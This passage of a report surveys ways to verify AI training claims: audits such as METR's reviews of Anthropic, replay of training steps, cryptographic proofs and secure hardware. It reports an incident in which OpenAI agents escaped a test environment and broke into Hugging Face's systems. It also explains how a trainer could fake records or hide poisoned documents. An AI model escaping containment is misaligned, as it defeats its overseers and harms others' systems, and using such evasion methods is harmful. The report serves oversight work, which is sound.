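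The manipulation task is probably the closest to a dispute over training. When the developer selects everything the auditor sees, more material doesn't help. An auditor could study a developer's summary of its training data for months without learning whether the summary was accurate. Fifty files that the auditor picked from the storage system would be more informative, because the developer would have had to falsify them in advance to deceive the auditor.

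### Showing an auditor secrets

Other businesses already let outsiders read their secrets. A company that is considering buying a rival may send in a "clean team", which can see the rival's prices and contracts but takes no part in decisions where using that knowledge would be improper. The team works in a "clean room", a physical or digital space that confidential material can't leave. Brundage and colleagues recommend similar arrangements for AI, backed by nondisclosure agreements and penalties for leaks. The Illinois act's provision for reading on the developer's premises is a version of this arrangement.

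For the biology filter, an auditor might sit at a computer supplied by the developer, read the filter's code, choose 5,000 documents from the training data and run the classifier on them. The auditor would release only a finding such as "three of the 5,000 documents scored above 0.8". The developer's sources and code would stay private, and the public could compare this figure with the developer's promise.

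These protections can get in the way of the audit. Developers will want to monitor the computers that auditors use, but seeing which files an auditor opens can also let them guess what the auditor suspects. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that the audited company can't observe or influence. They also mention splitting the work so that no auditor learns the whole recipe. That might work for checking the data filter, but it would work less well for Claim 5, because the effect of a grader depends on everything else the developer rewarded, so somebody has to see all of it together.

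Secure hardware may eventually protect both sides by running the auditor's tests on the developer's model without showing the tests to the developer or the model to the auditor. OpenMined, which makes software for this purpose, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI model read the most sensitive material and summarise it for the auditor. The auditor would then need a reason to trust the summary, which would be harder to find if the developer had built the model that wrote it.

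Privacy law may restrict who can see a dataset, and export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain technical information. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do when a client withholds its accounts. Otherwise, companies could pass more easily by withholding their worst records.

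### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Access still depends on what each company will agree to. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that the only outside investigation was done by three researchers over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact anything that wasn't public.

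METR's work at Anthropic gives a fuller picture because METR published several reviews within a few weeks under different terms. On 20 October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. The reviewers used only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions before publication.

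Part of the argument they reviewed was about training. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes the claim that the specific training processes behind these models were "somewhat unlikely" to have produced a hidden and pervasive misalignment. Reviewers who have only the developer's report can judge whether such an argument is coherent, but they can't compare it with the training logs or discover a training run the report omits.

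Jurkovic and colleagues thought the overall risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Even limited access to unpublished material changed their assessment, because examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

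Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people received company equipment and a place to work, while Anthropic kept the right to redact some sensitive findings. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic would have no veto over publication of the team's risk analysis. Anthropic said some commercially sensitive information has to stay confidential, such as information about compute and training.

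METR was by then near the end of a longer assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. That question differs from how the company trained a particular model, but it required much the same evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and that they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. In duration and access, this was close to an AAL-2 audit of a single question.

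METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although a factor nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Internal records let METR rule out that explanation using figures that outsiders could not otherwise see.

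The public can't repeat the exercise. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included key intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it had negotiated the right to say that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Without that right, readers might have assumed the published evidence was complete.

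METR also gave no figures for separate stages of training and no forecasts for future models, and it was unsure how far benchmark scores reflect real-world ability. It had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. Records of how computing power is divided are on the list of things an AAL-2 auditor should see.

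Access to the private documents let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its internal ones. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in its public August risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. In the private version, the central estimate was a factor of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Using numbers from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

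Anthropic's public sentence was not false, so a search for false statements might have missed it. But the factor of two mattered for whether the company's models had crossed a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February edition, judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

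Redaction had been less of a problem earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that, except where noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. This may be because the pilot was about whether such agents might escape human control, while the November assessment was about how a company makes better models. An audit of training data or reward design would deal even more directly with what developers want to hide from one another, so its published version would probably look more like the November report.

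Officials, like the public, have been unable to see the missing evidence. The chair of the House of Commons business committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in late November. In reply, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but declined to give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that withholding this material makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

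Under Brundage and colleagues' AAL-3, an oversight body would receive the unredacted report and could inspect the audit itself, so the auditor would have at least one informed critic outside the company. The Commerce Department could play part of that role for the largest American developers under the FRONTIER Act. Until some authority does this, anyone who doubts METR's figure has to judge it by METR's reputation, its description of what is missing, and the assessed company's broad agreement.

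## Can a verifier check a training run by repeating parts of it?

An auditor who has all the training data still needs a way to link it to the finished weights. The most direct way is *replay*, which means re-running selected training steps to check that they produce the recorded result.

Replay is possible because each step of training is a calculation with definite inputs:

(Wₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₁) = F(Wₜ, sₜ, Bₜ).

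Here Wₜ stands for the weights before step t, and Bₜ for the batch of text the model reads in that step. F is the training code with its settings, and sₜ is whatever else the software carries from one step to the next, such as running averages of recent adjustments. Anyone who has these inputs can repeat the calculation and compare the results. The verifier can start at any step that has a full checkpoint, which supplies Wₜ and sₜ.

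### Committing before the check

Replay would prove little if the trainer could change its records after learning which steps the verifier had chosen. The trainer therefore first publishes a *commitment*, a short cryptographic fingerprint that ties it to the data and weights it has at that time without revealing them. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020), from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, describes how to do this with a hash tree. The trainer fingerprints each item in its records, including the code, the settings, the order of the data and every checkpoint. It then combines the fingerprints in pairs, fingerprints each pair, and repeats this until a single fingerprint remains, which it signs. If the tree has a million items, the trainer can later prove that one checkpoint was among them by revealing that checkpoint and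 about 20 fingerprints.

Suppose a run has 100,000 steps and the trainer saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, dividing the run into 1,000 segments. The verifier picks 50 segments at random. For each one, the trainer supplies the checkpoints at both ends and the batches in between. The verifier confirms that these match the commitment and repeats the 100 steps. Repeating all 50 segments takes 5% of the original computation. The verifier sees only the data in those segments, so most of the training set stays private.

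The trainer must not be able to predict which segments the verifier will check. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing them with a random number that doesn't exist until after the commitment, such as one from the next block of a public blockchain. It also points out that each segment must begin with the weights that ended the one before, and the last must end with the model that the trainer submitted. Otherwise, a segment that replays perfectly might come from the training of some other model. The verifier can check all of these joins, because each check only requires comparing fingerprints.

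### Proof of learning

The best-known early version of this idea is *proof of learning*, from Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*. They had two uses in mind. The owner of a stolen model could prove that it had done the training, and a company that farmed out training to strangers' computers could check their work. The trainer creates the proof as it goes:

1. It draws the initial weights at random from a stated distribution.
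2. At every step, it records the settings, which examples were in the batch, and a fingerprint of those examples.
3. Every k steps, it saves the weights.
4. At the end, it encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and publishes it, ideally with a timestamp.

The verifier first runs a statistical test on the initial weights, to check that the trainer didn't start from a model that had already learned something. In Jia and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers, one model failed the test after an average of only seven training steps and the other after a single step. A trainer that did start from an existing model has to supply a proof for that model too, and so on back to a random start.

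Next, the verifier measures how far the weights moved between each pair of consecutive saved checkpoints. For each pass through the data, it replays the segments where the weights moved most and accepts the record if its results are close enough to the saved ones. Jia and colleagues chose the largest movements because genuine updates tend to be small, and a made-up record is likely to contain a jump somewhere. Their image models trained for 78,000 steps over 200 passes. Replaying one 12-step segment per pass would repeat 2,400 steps, or about 3% of the run.

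Jia and colleagues argued that faking a training record would take at least as much computing as honest training. Other researchers later used less computing than honest training to forge records that passed the check.

### Why an honest replay may not match

The verifier has to accept results that are "close enough" because computers round their numbers, so the order of an addition can change the answer. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00 after rounding, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. The graphics processors (GPUs) used for training split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different chips split them differently. Each discrepancy is tiny, but the next training step starts from the slightly different weights.

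Jia and colleagues measured how quickly these discrepancies grow. On their scale, 0 means identical weights and 1 is the distance between two models trained independently from scratch. Replaying an image model's training one step at a time gave an error of about 0.001. Replaying the entire run from the same starting weights, with the same data in the same order, gave about 0.96. A software setting meant to remove randomness reduced the error to about 0.57 for the smaller of the two models tested and didn't help with the larger one. Verifiers therefore replay short segments and accept differences below a set tolerance.

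A dishonest trainer can exploit a loose tolerance. Nguyen and colleagues set their tolerance by replaying parts of their own honest run. For one type of image model, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, where 1 means an error as large as the model's entire change over the segment. In one test, the trainer stopped training 35 steps into a 50-step segment and made up the rest. The error was 0.58 and the tolerance was 0.65, so the segment passed.

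The alternative is to make every machine round the same way. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) at Gensyn, a company that makes software for distributed training, did this in *OPEN-1B*. Their software forces different kinds of processor to add numbers in the same order, round at the same points and draw the same random numbers. It also fixes the order of the data, however many machines share the work. They used it to train a language model with 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, in 80,957 steps. Engineering problems interrupted the run several times, and the team checked each restart by comparing fingerprints for the steps they had to repeat.

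The team published the data, code and checkpoints, so anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and should get the same weights, down to the last bit. The verifier doesn't have to tolerate small mismatches, so a trainer has no margin in which to hide a small change. But training was about five times slower than with standard optimised software. Partly for this reason, the team used a tenth as many tokens as were used to train OLMo 2 1B, a similar open model. Their model's average benchmark score was 25.4, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B. A developer paying for a very large run would have a strong reason to prefer standard software and a verifier that tolerates small mismatches.

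### Proof of training data

Making a forgery cost more than training would deter a thief who wants to claim someone else's model, but a developer hiding an illegal data source might gladly pay that much. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) therefore sets a stricter goal, *proof of training data*: a protocol by which a trainer convinces a verifier which data produced a given set of weights, even if the trainer can spend a great deal on cheating. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) suggests one use for such a check. It proposes a public trust that would license web data to AI developers and would need to verify that they had trained on its data alone.

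In Choi and colleagues' protocol, the trainer gives the verifier its data, code and checkpoints, and the verifier promises to keep them secret. To limit the trainer's freedom to arrange a convenient run, the protocol says the trainer must fingerprint every item in the dataset and combine the fingerprints with a short number it chooses to produce a random seed. That seed determines both the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing one letter in one document changes the seed and produces a completely different order. To declare a false dataset afterwards, the trainer would need one that happened to generate the order actually used, and the only known way to find one is trial and error.

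The verifier also needs a cheap way to tell whether each checkpoint really came from the data listed for it. Choi and colleagues found that language models temporarily *overfit* to what they have just read, meaning that they predict it better than similar text they haven't seen. For a document d and weights W, they define

M(d, W) = average prediction error on unseen text − prediction error on d.

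M jumps just after the model trains on d, then gradually falls as training continues. The verifier can sample the documents listed for segment 10, compute M at the neighbouring checkpoints, and check whether it peaks at the end of segment 10. This requires only predictions, which take less compute than training. Testing 1% of the data in every segment would use about 1.3% of the original training compute, not counting any replays.

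The researchers trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, saving 18 checkpoints in each run. They also tested published checkpoints of models with up to a billion weights. The effect was clearer in larger models but seemed to weaken near the end of training, when the adjustments to the weights become smaller. The test detected checkpoints that the researchers had made by blending two others instead of training. It also detected skipped data, even when only 5% of a segment was left out.

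Added data were harder to detect. The researchers increased the data in one segment by 50% with more of the same kind of web text, or by 5% with computer code. The overfitting test showed nothing unusual, because the verifier can only test documents it knows about. The extra training moved the weights further than usual in that segment, which would give a verifier a reason to replay it, and the replay showed a mismatch. However, a modest amount of data added to a few segments might not move the weights far enough to be noticed. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their protocol can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors. The protocol therefore can't check Claim 1, unless the developer copied a large part of the newspaper's archive.

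### How many steps must the verifier replay?

If nothing else points to the false steps, the verifier has to find them by chance. Suppose a fraction f of the steps is false and the verifier replays m steps at random. If a false step always fails the replay and an honest one always passes, the chance of finding at least one false step follows the same formula as the search for contaminated bottles of injection fluid:

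1 − (1 − f)ᵐ.

| Share of steps that are false | Chance of detection with 300 replays | Replays needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |

When the faked fraction f is small, a verifier needs about 3/f replays for a 95% chance of catching the fraud. The length of the run hardly matters unless the verifier replays a large part of it. Replay is therefore very efficient against large-scale fraud. A verifier could catch a trainer who faked a tenth of a million-step run by repeating a few dozen steps.

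Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula on small networks with up to 500,000 weights. In some runs, the trainer skipped the last part of training and made up the records for it. The verifier replayed ten segments. When the trainer had faked 10% of the run, the formula predicted that up to 35% of the faked runs would go undetected, and 31% to 49% did, depending on the type of network. When the trainer had faked half, the verifier caught every run. Statistical tests detected the made-up records little better than chance, so the replays were essential. The verifier also caught every run in which the trainer had mislabelled some training examples, because the bad labels affected every segment.

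Their method would do much worse against a trainer who tampered with a single segment, because the verifier's chance of selecting that segment was between 1.5% and 12%. In a similar calculation in 2020, Berghoff found that a trainer who falsified five of a run's 2,500 segments would escape detection about 90% of the time if the verifier checked 50.

Repeating a sample of steps could miss a small, harmful addition, and 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. Suppose someone had slipped one undeclared document into each of 250 steps of the OPEN-1B run. About 0.3% of the steps would be false, and 300 replays would have a 60% chance of hitting one. But each step in the main part of that run used 4.7 million tokens, enough for about 3,500 documents of average length, so all 250 could fit into one step. The chance of detection would then be less than 0.4%. The poison might not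 work as well in a single step, since Souly and colleagues scattered theirs through the data, but the verifier can't count on that.

To be 95% sure of finding a single false step, a verifier would have to replay 95% of the run. Donaghy and colleagues suggest having many volunteers each check some of the steps until they have covered them all. At the speed the team measured, one of the H100 chips used for training would need roughly 15 minutes to replay a typical step and more than two years to replay them all. A few hundred volunteers with such chips could finish in days. Volunteers can do this because the data are public. A commercial developer would have to show its whole dataset to everyone who took part.

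### Replaying steps during training

Saving checkpoints for a later check takes time and storage. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, have the trainer's own machines do the replays while training is under way. Their system was designed for academic research, where readers of a paper can seldom afford to repeat its experiments. At each step, it does the following:

1. Before the step, it records fingerprints of the weights, of the optimiser's state (the running averages mentioned earlier) and of the batch.
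2. The trainer carries out the step, and the system records fingerprints of the new weights and state.
3. A random draw, which depends on the fingerprints just recorded, decides whether to check the step. In the main tests, this happened 1% of the time.
4. If so, the system repeats the step with a sealed copy of the training code and compares the results.
5. It signs the entry, links it to the previous one in a hash chain, and replaces the signing key.

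The trainer can't cheat only on the unchecked steps, because it has to commit to the result before the steps to be checked are drawn. Computing an ordinary fingerprint of billions of weights at every step would be slow, so the system multiplies each table of weights by a fixed set of random directions and fingerprints the much smaller result. To change the weights without changing this smaller result, a trainer would have to alter many of them at once. Liu and Sharma tried to train a model with 100 million weights to behave differently without changing its fingerprint, and every altered version they plotted failed the check.

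A verifier later confirms that the signatures are valid, that each step began where the last one ended, and that the final model's fingerprint appears in the record. This takes one CPU core and no GPUs. The verifier needs the initial and final weights, so for a closed model, an auditor with access to them would have to do the check.

The record also contains a fingerprint of every short sequence of tokens in each batch. A newspaper could fingerprint its own articles in the same way and search for matches, without the developer revealing the rest of its data. A search that found no matches would be much better evidence for Claim 1 than a developer's summary of its sources. However, this method would miss paraphrases and any articles the trainer added in a few undeclared steps.

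Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. These tests used two GPUs, and the system could do some of its copying while the GPUs waited for each other. When tampering was spread evenly over the run, the system was nearly certain to detect the amounts that earlier research had found harmful. Since it checks 1% of steps, it has a 95% chance of catching a trainer who falsifies 300 steps, a 10% chance for ten, and a 1% chance for one.

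The method depends on software that runs on the trainer's computers. It holds the signing keys, decides which steps to check and reports the results. Liu and Sharma scrambled its code to make it hard to understand, and they assume the trainer can't copy, alter or imitate it. They gave the software to an AI agent and told it to produce a convincing false record, but it hadn't succeeded after eight hours. They didn't commission a full security audit, and they don't claim the protection is complete. A company with a lot of money at stake could put far more effort into breaking it. Liu and Sharma say a cryptographic proof could remove the need to trust the software, but it would be slower.

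### What a successful replay leaves open

A replay can match perfectly even if the training data are bad. Berghoff stresses that replay establishes which data the trainer used, not whether those data are free of manipulation, and that a verifier needs separate methods to detect poison. Poisoned documents that the developer declares in good faith will pass, and so will innocent-looking answers from a misaligned teacher model. For Claim 2, the biology filter, replay would give an auditor good reason to believe that the committed files produced the model, but deciding which texts count as hazardous would still require judgement.

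For Claim 3, a verifier can replay a sample of steps to confirm how much computation each step needed, and can get the number of steps from the record. This supports the developer's figure for the declared run but can't reveal a run the developer never declared.

Reinforcement learning is harder to replay because the model produces its own training data during training. Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't apply to it, since the trainer can't derive a seed from data that don't exist yet. None of the five teams that ran replay experiments included reinforcement learning.

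A trainer could save every answer, tool result and score as the batch. The verifier could then repeat the adjustment to the weights, but this wouldn't show that the saved material was genuine. If the model searched the live web in March, the pages may have changed by September, and the verifier would have to trust the saved copies. The verifier could rerun a grader that was a fixed program or a stored model, but not a human rater or another company's model that had since been updated. The saved records matter for Claim 4 because the training code may look the same whether or not the grader read the model's reasoning. To check the claim, the verifier would need the exact text each grader received and some reason to believe that the trainer had saved it faithfully.

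Replay is also unproven at the scale of the largest models. By the usual rule of thumb, training OPEN-1B took about 4 × 10²¹ operations. The Illinois audit law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 26,000 times as many. Replaying 1% of a run at that threshold would take about 260 times as much computing as the entire OPEN-1B run.

Storage needs grow too. At the numerical precision that Donaghy and colleagues used, a full checkpoint of a model with 100 billion weights would take up about a terabyte, and 1,000 of them would take up about a petabyte. Nguyen and colleagues reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17 by drawing the sample during training and deleting the checkpoints they didn't need. But if a trainer knows the total number of checks and can see when the last one has happened, it can fake the rest of the run without being caught.

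An assessor would also need a cluster large enough to hold the model, and permission to copy the model, the developer's most valuable secret, onto it. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could instead rerun the chosen segments itself, saving checkpoints at shorter intervals until the pieces were small enough for the assessor to check. If the assessor uses the developer's cluster for the whole job, it has to trust that cluster's output.

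## Can cryptographic proofs or secure hardware vouch for training?

An assessor who replays a training run must either copy the developer's model and data onto outside machines or trust results from the developer's machines. Zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware can avoid this choice. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a computation was done correctly and reveals nothing else about its private inputs. Secure hardware runs the computation in a region that the machine's owner can't alter, then signs a report of what ran there. Proofs are still far too slow for a large training run. Hardware is much faster, but the assessor has to trust the chip's maker and, to some extent, whoever has physical possession of the chip.

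### What a proof of training establishes

The developer publishes commitments to its dataset, starting weights and final weights, along with a description of the training procedure. It then computes a proof that this procedure, applied to the committed data and starting weights, produces the committed final weights. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the data or weights or having access to the developer's machines. However, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the training procedure does not stay secret, because either the proof or the method of checking it has to specify the procedure. Developers may still object to this, since they often treat their training methods as trade secrets too.

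*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how such proofs work. The developer rewrites every calculation in the run as equations between whole numbers. Training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. The *sumcheck protocol* lets a verifier check a long sum without adding it up. In each round, the developer sends a short formula and the verifier replies with a random number, which reduces the claim to one about a sum with half as many terms. A sum of about a billion terms (2³⁰) takes 30 rounds. The verifier then only has to check one point against the commitments.

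A prover who lies about the sum can escape only if one of the verifier's random numbers happens to hide the lie. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, use a number system with about 2²⁵⁴ values. If each round's formula is quadratic, the chance of escaping over 30 rounds is at most

30 × 2 / 2²⁵⁴ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁷⁵.

The great advantage of a cryptographic proof over replay is that it can cover every training step. If one step in a 100,000-step run is false, replaying 300 steps at random has a 0.3% chance of finding it. A proof covering every step would almost certainly fail, so nobody could add 250 undeclared documents to one step. As with replay, poisoned documents in the committed dataset would still pass, and so would a file of made-up human ratings.

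Rounding is also a problem. Training software uses floating-point numbers, which proof systems convert to whole numbers. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) note in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* that existing systems verify this rounded calculation, not the exact one. Small differences grow over a long run, so a developer that trained in the usual way might get a valid proof for weights slightly different from the ones it released. To avoid this, the developer would have to train with the proof system's arithmetic from the start.

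### Asking questions about hidden data

A newspaper that wants to know what a model's hidden training files contain needs more than a proof that those files produced the model. ZkAudit, a protocol that Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues presented in 2024, therefore has two stages. First, the developer commits to the data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Then an auditor sends a question about the committed data or model. The developer computes the answer privately and publishes it with a proof that it ran the auditor's calculation on the same committed files.

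To test Claim 1, that the developer used no data from one newspaper's archive, the newspaper could ask how many 50-word passages in the dataset match its articles. If the answer is zero, the second proof shows that the committed files contain no matching passage, and the first shows that the training run used only those files. No search of a developer's records could give that much assurance about the run. The test would still miss paraphrases, including any that another model produced from the archive.

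Somebody has to decide which questions to allow. One count reveals very little, but a competitor who could ask about a million websites one at a time would soon have a list of the developer's sources.

For Claim 2, the auditor might ask how many documents score above 0.8 on a biology-hazard classifier. This requires a proof that the classifier gave each score. Proofs of a model's output have become much faster. Xia and colleagues list a result from the company Attestable, which proved 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights on one H100 chip. At that speed, one chip would take about 6,000 years to check all 10 trillion tokens in the earlier example, but about a day and a half to check a random sample of 5,000 documents. A real filter would probably use a smaller, faster model. The auditor should pick the sample after the developer has committed to the dataset, so that the developer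 can't clean up only those documents.

### From a thousand weights to 13 billion

Proving the training itself takes far more computation. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares several systems, starting with one that Garg and colleagues built in 2023 for logistic regression, a simple statistical method. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that proved training steps for an image classifier with 10 million weights. Liao and colleagues later proved fine-tuning of language models, but only with LoRA, a low-compute method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

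| System | What the proof covers | Largest model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, 2023 | A whole training run | About 1,000 weights | 10 minutes, plus an hour for commitments |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024 | One training step | 10 million weights | 15 minutes, plus 4 for commitments |
| ZkAudit, 2024 | One training step | 3.5 million weights | 5 minutes, including commitments |
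| Liao and colleagues, 2025 | One LoRA fine-tuning step | 13 billion weights, nearly all frozen | 2–4 minutes, plus 3–9 for commitments |
| Liang and colleagues, 2026 | The finished model's score on a chosen text | 13 billion weights | 2 minutes, plus about half an hour to commit to the weights once |

The teams used different hardware and kinds of model, so the times are only roughly comparable. Proving time depends heavily on design. Liu and Sharma cite a system that proves an update to a simpler network of 10 million weights in under a second.

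Each step in Liao and colleagues' tests used a single training example. For the slowest of their 13-billion-weight models, proving a run of 10,000 such steps would take one GPU about 29 days, not counting the commitments. Several GPUs could share the work, and checking each step's proof takes less than four seconds. A small company might accept that much computation for a medical or financial model that it fine-tunes once.

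A frontier developer could not feasibly prove its pretraining this way. Xia and colleagues estimate that proving one of these fine-tuning steps takes about 1,000 times as long as running it. If the same ratio held for pretraining, proving a three-month run would take 250 years on the same cluster. The ratio could well be higher, because pretraining changes every weight. Liu and Sharma's method of recording fingerprints and replaying a few steps takes far less computation, so a developer would choose it despite its weaker guarantee.

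Proofs are slow partly because AI chips get their speed from arithmetic on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers about 256 bits long. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights, this took about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, so the software handled one layer at a time. Xia and colleagues measured six proof systems and found that no single operation dominates the computation, so a chip that speeds up only one operation may not make the whole proof much faster. Only three of the 20 specialised accelerators they reviewed had been tested on machine-learning models.

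Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation by leaving training out of the proof. The developer commits to its finished model before the auditor chooses some text, so it can't train the model on that text first. The developer then proves how well the model predicts the text. The times that Liang and colleagues report are sums of separate measurements of the main operations on synthetic inputs. They call this a proof of training because people judge training by such scores. But it proves only a test result and gives no information about which data or rewards produced the model, even if a developer offers it in support of one of the five sample claims.

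### Signed reports from the chips

Trusted execution environments avoid this arithmetic because the chip trains the model with ordinary numbers. Xia and colleagues describe the approach as fast. Much of the extra work is encrypting data that leave the protected region, so the overhead of a large run would depend heavily on how much data its chips exchange.

Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey, describe the result as a certificate that a particular program turned a particular input into a particular output. For the biology filter, a developer could link several of them:

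1. The first report contains fingerprints of the filter program, its cutoff score, the files that went in and the files that came out.
2. The second covers a training program that refuses any file missing from the first report's output. It contains fingerprints of that program, its settings and each checkpoint.
3. The last contains the fingerprint of the released weights and shows which checkpoint they came from.

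An assessor who trusted the hardware could follow this chain from the raw files to the model without seeing any of the files. A large run uses thousands of chips and usually restarts several times, so the assessor would need a report for every machine and would have to check that each restart began from a previously signed checkpoint.

Secure hardware can also help with records that replay cannot check. According to Allen and colleagues, it can show that a program fetched its data from a particular website, although not that the data are correct. Such a record for every file in a dataset would be good evidence of where the developer got its text. For Claim 4, about written reasoning, the protected program could record the exact text it sent to each grader during reinforcement learning. But the hardware would sign faulty code too. If a mistake in the code exposed the model's reasoning to the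 grader, the report would still be genuine, and somebody would have to read the code or the record to find the mistake.

Auditors can use the same hardware for an *attestable audit*, in which a protected region runs their tests on the developer's model and signs the result. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) explain that both sides approve the code beforehand. They suggest checking that the tested weights match those from training or those in public use. With that check, an assessor could know that a test score and a training history belong to the same model.

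All of this depends on trusting several parties. The manufacturer, or anyone who obtains its keys, could produce a report for software that never ran. The developers of the approved software may have left a flaw that gives the owner access.

The owner also has the chips in its own building. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) notes that hardware security specialists generally believe someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its attestation. Scher and Thiergart likewise doubted in 2024 that existing AI chips could withstand a well-resourced government. A company worried about its reputation might not try such an attack, but AAL-4, the highest of the proposed audit levels, assumes an opponent who would. Shavit proposes that inspectors examine some of the chips afterwards, because most physical attacks leave damage that is very hard to hide. Another proposal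 is to put the chip in an enclosure that destroys it if anyone tampers with it.

### The runs nobody declared

Even a perfect proof or signed report covers only the run that the developer chose to declare. The developer could have trained another model on the newspaper's archive, used it to write part of the declared dataset, and deleted that model. It could also have used more computing power on the released model than it admitted. To rule these out, an assessor has to find out what the rest of the developer's chips were doing.

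Shavit proposed a way for governments to check compliance with limits on training, whether set at home or by treaty. At random moments, each chip's built-in software would record a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The developer would keep a full record of every training run and would have to match each fingerprint to a recorded run. Inspectors would pick chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, read the fingerprints and look for tampering. Governments would also track chips from the factory onward so that nobody could build a secret stock.

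The inspectors need to find only one chip from a hidden run. If the run used a fraction q of the chips, and each of those has a chance v of holding a telltale fingerprint, then inspecting s chips catches the run with probability

1 − (1 − qv)ˢ.

Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine to enforce a limit of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, almost exactly the European threshold for systemic risk. With 100,000 H100 chips, each recording a fingerprint every ten days on average, inspectors would have to examine 771 chips a year for a 90% chance of catching a violation within 30 days. With 10 million chips, they would have to examine about 77,000 a year. For a future world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could do the work, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

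These figures apply to runs at least twice the limit, because a fingerprint from the first half of such a run would look like permitted training. Catching smaller violations takes more inspections. The scheme also needs chips with the right security features, which many chips already sold lacked, and a way to distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling.

### A budget for Claim 3

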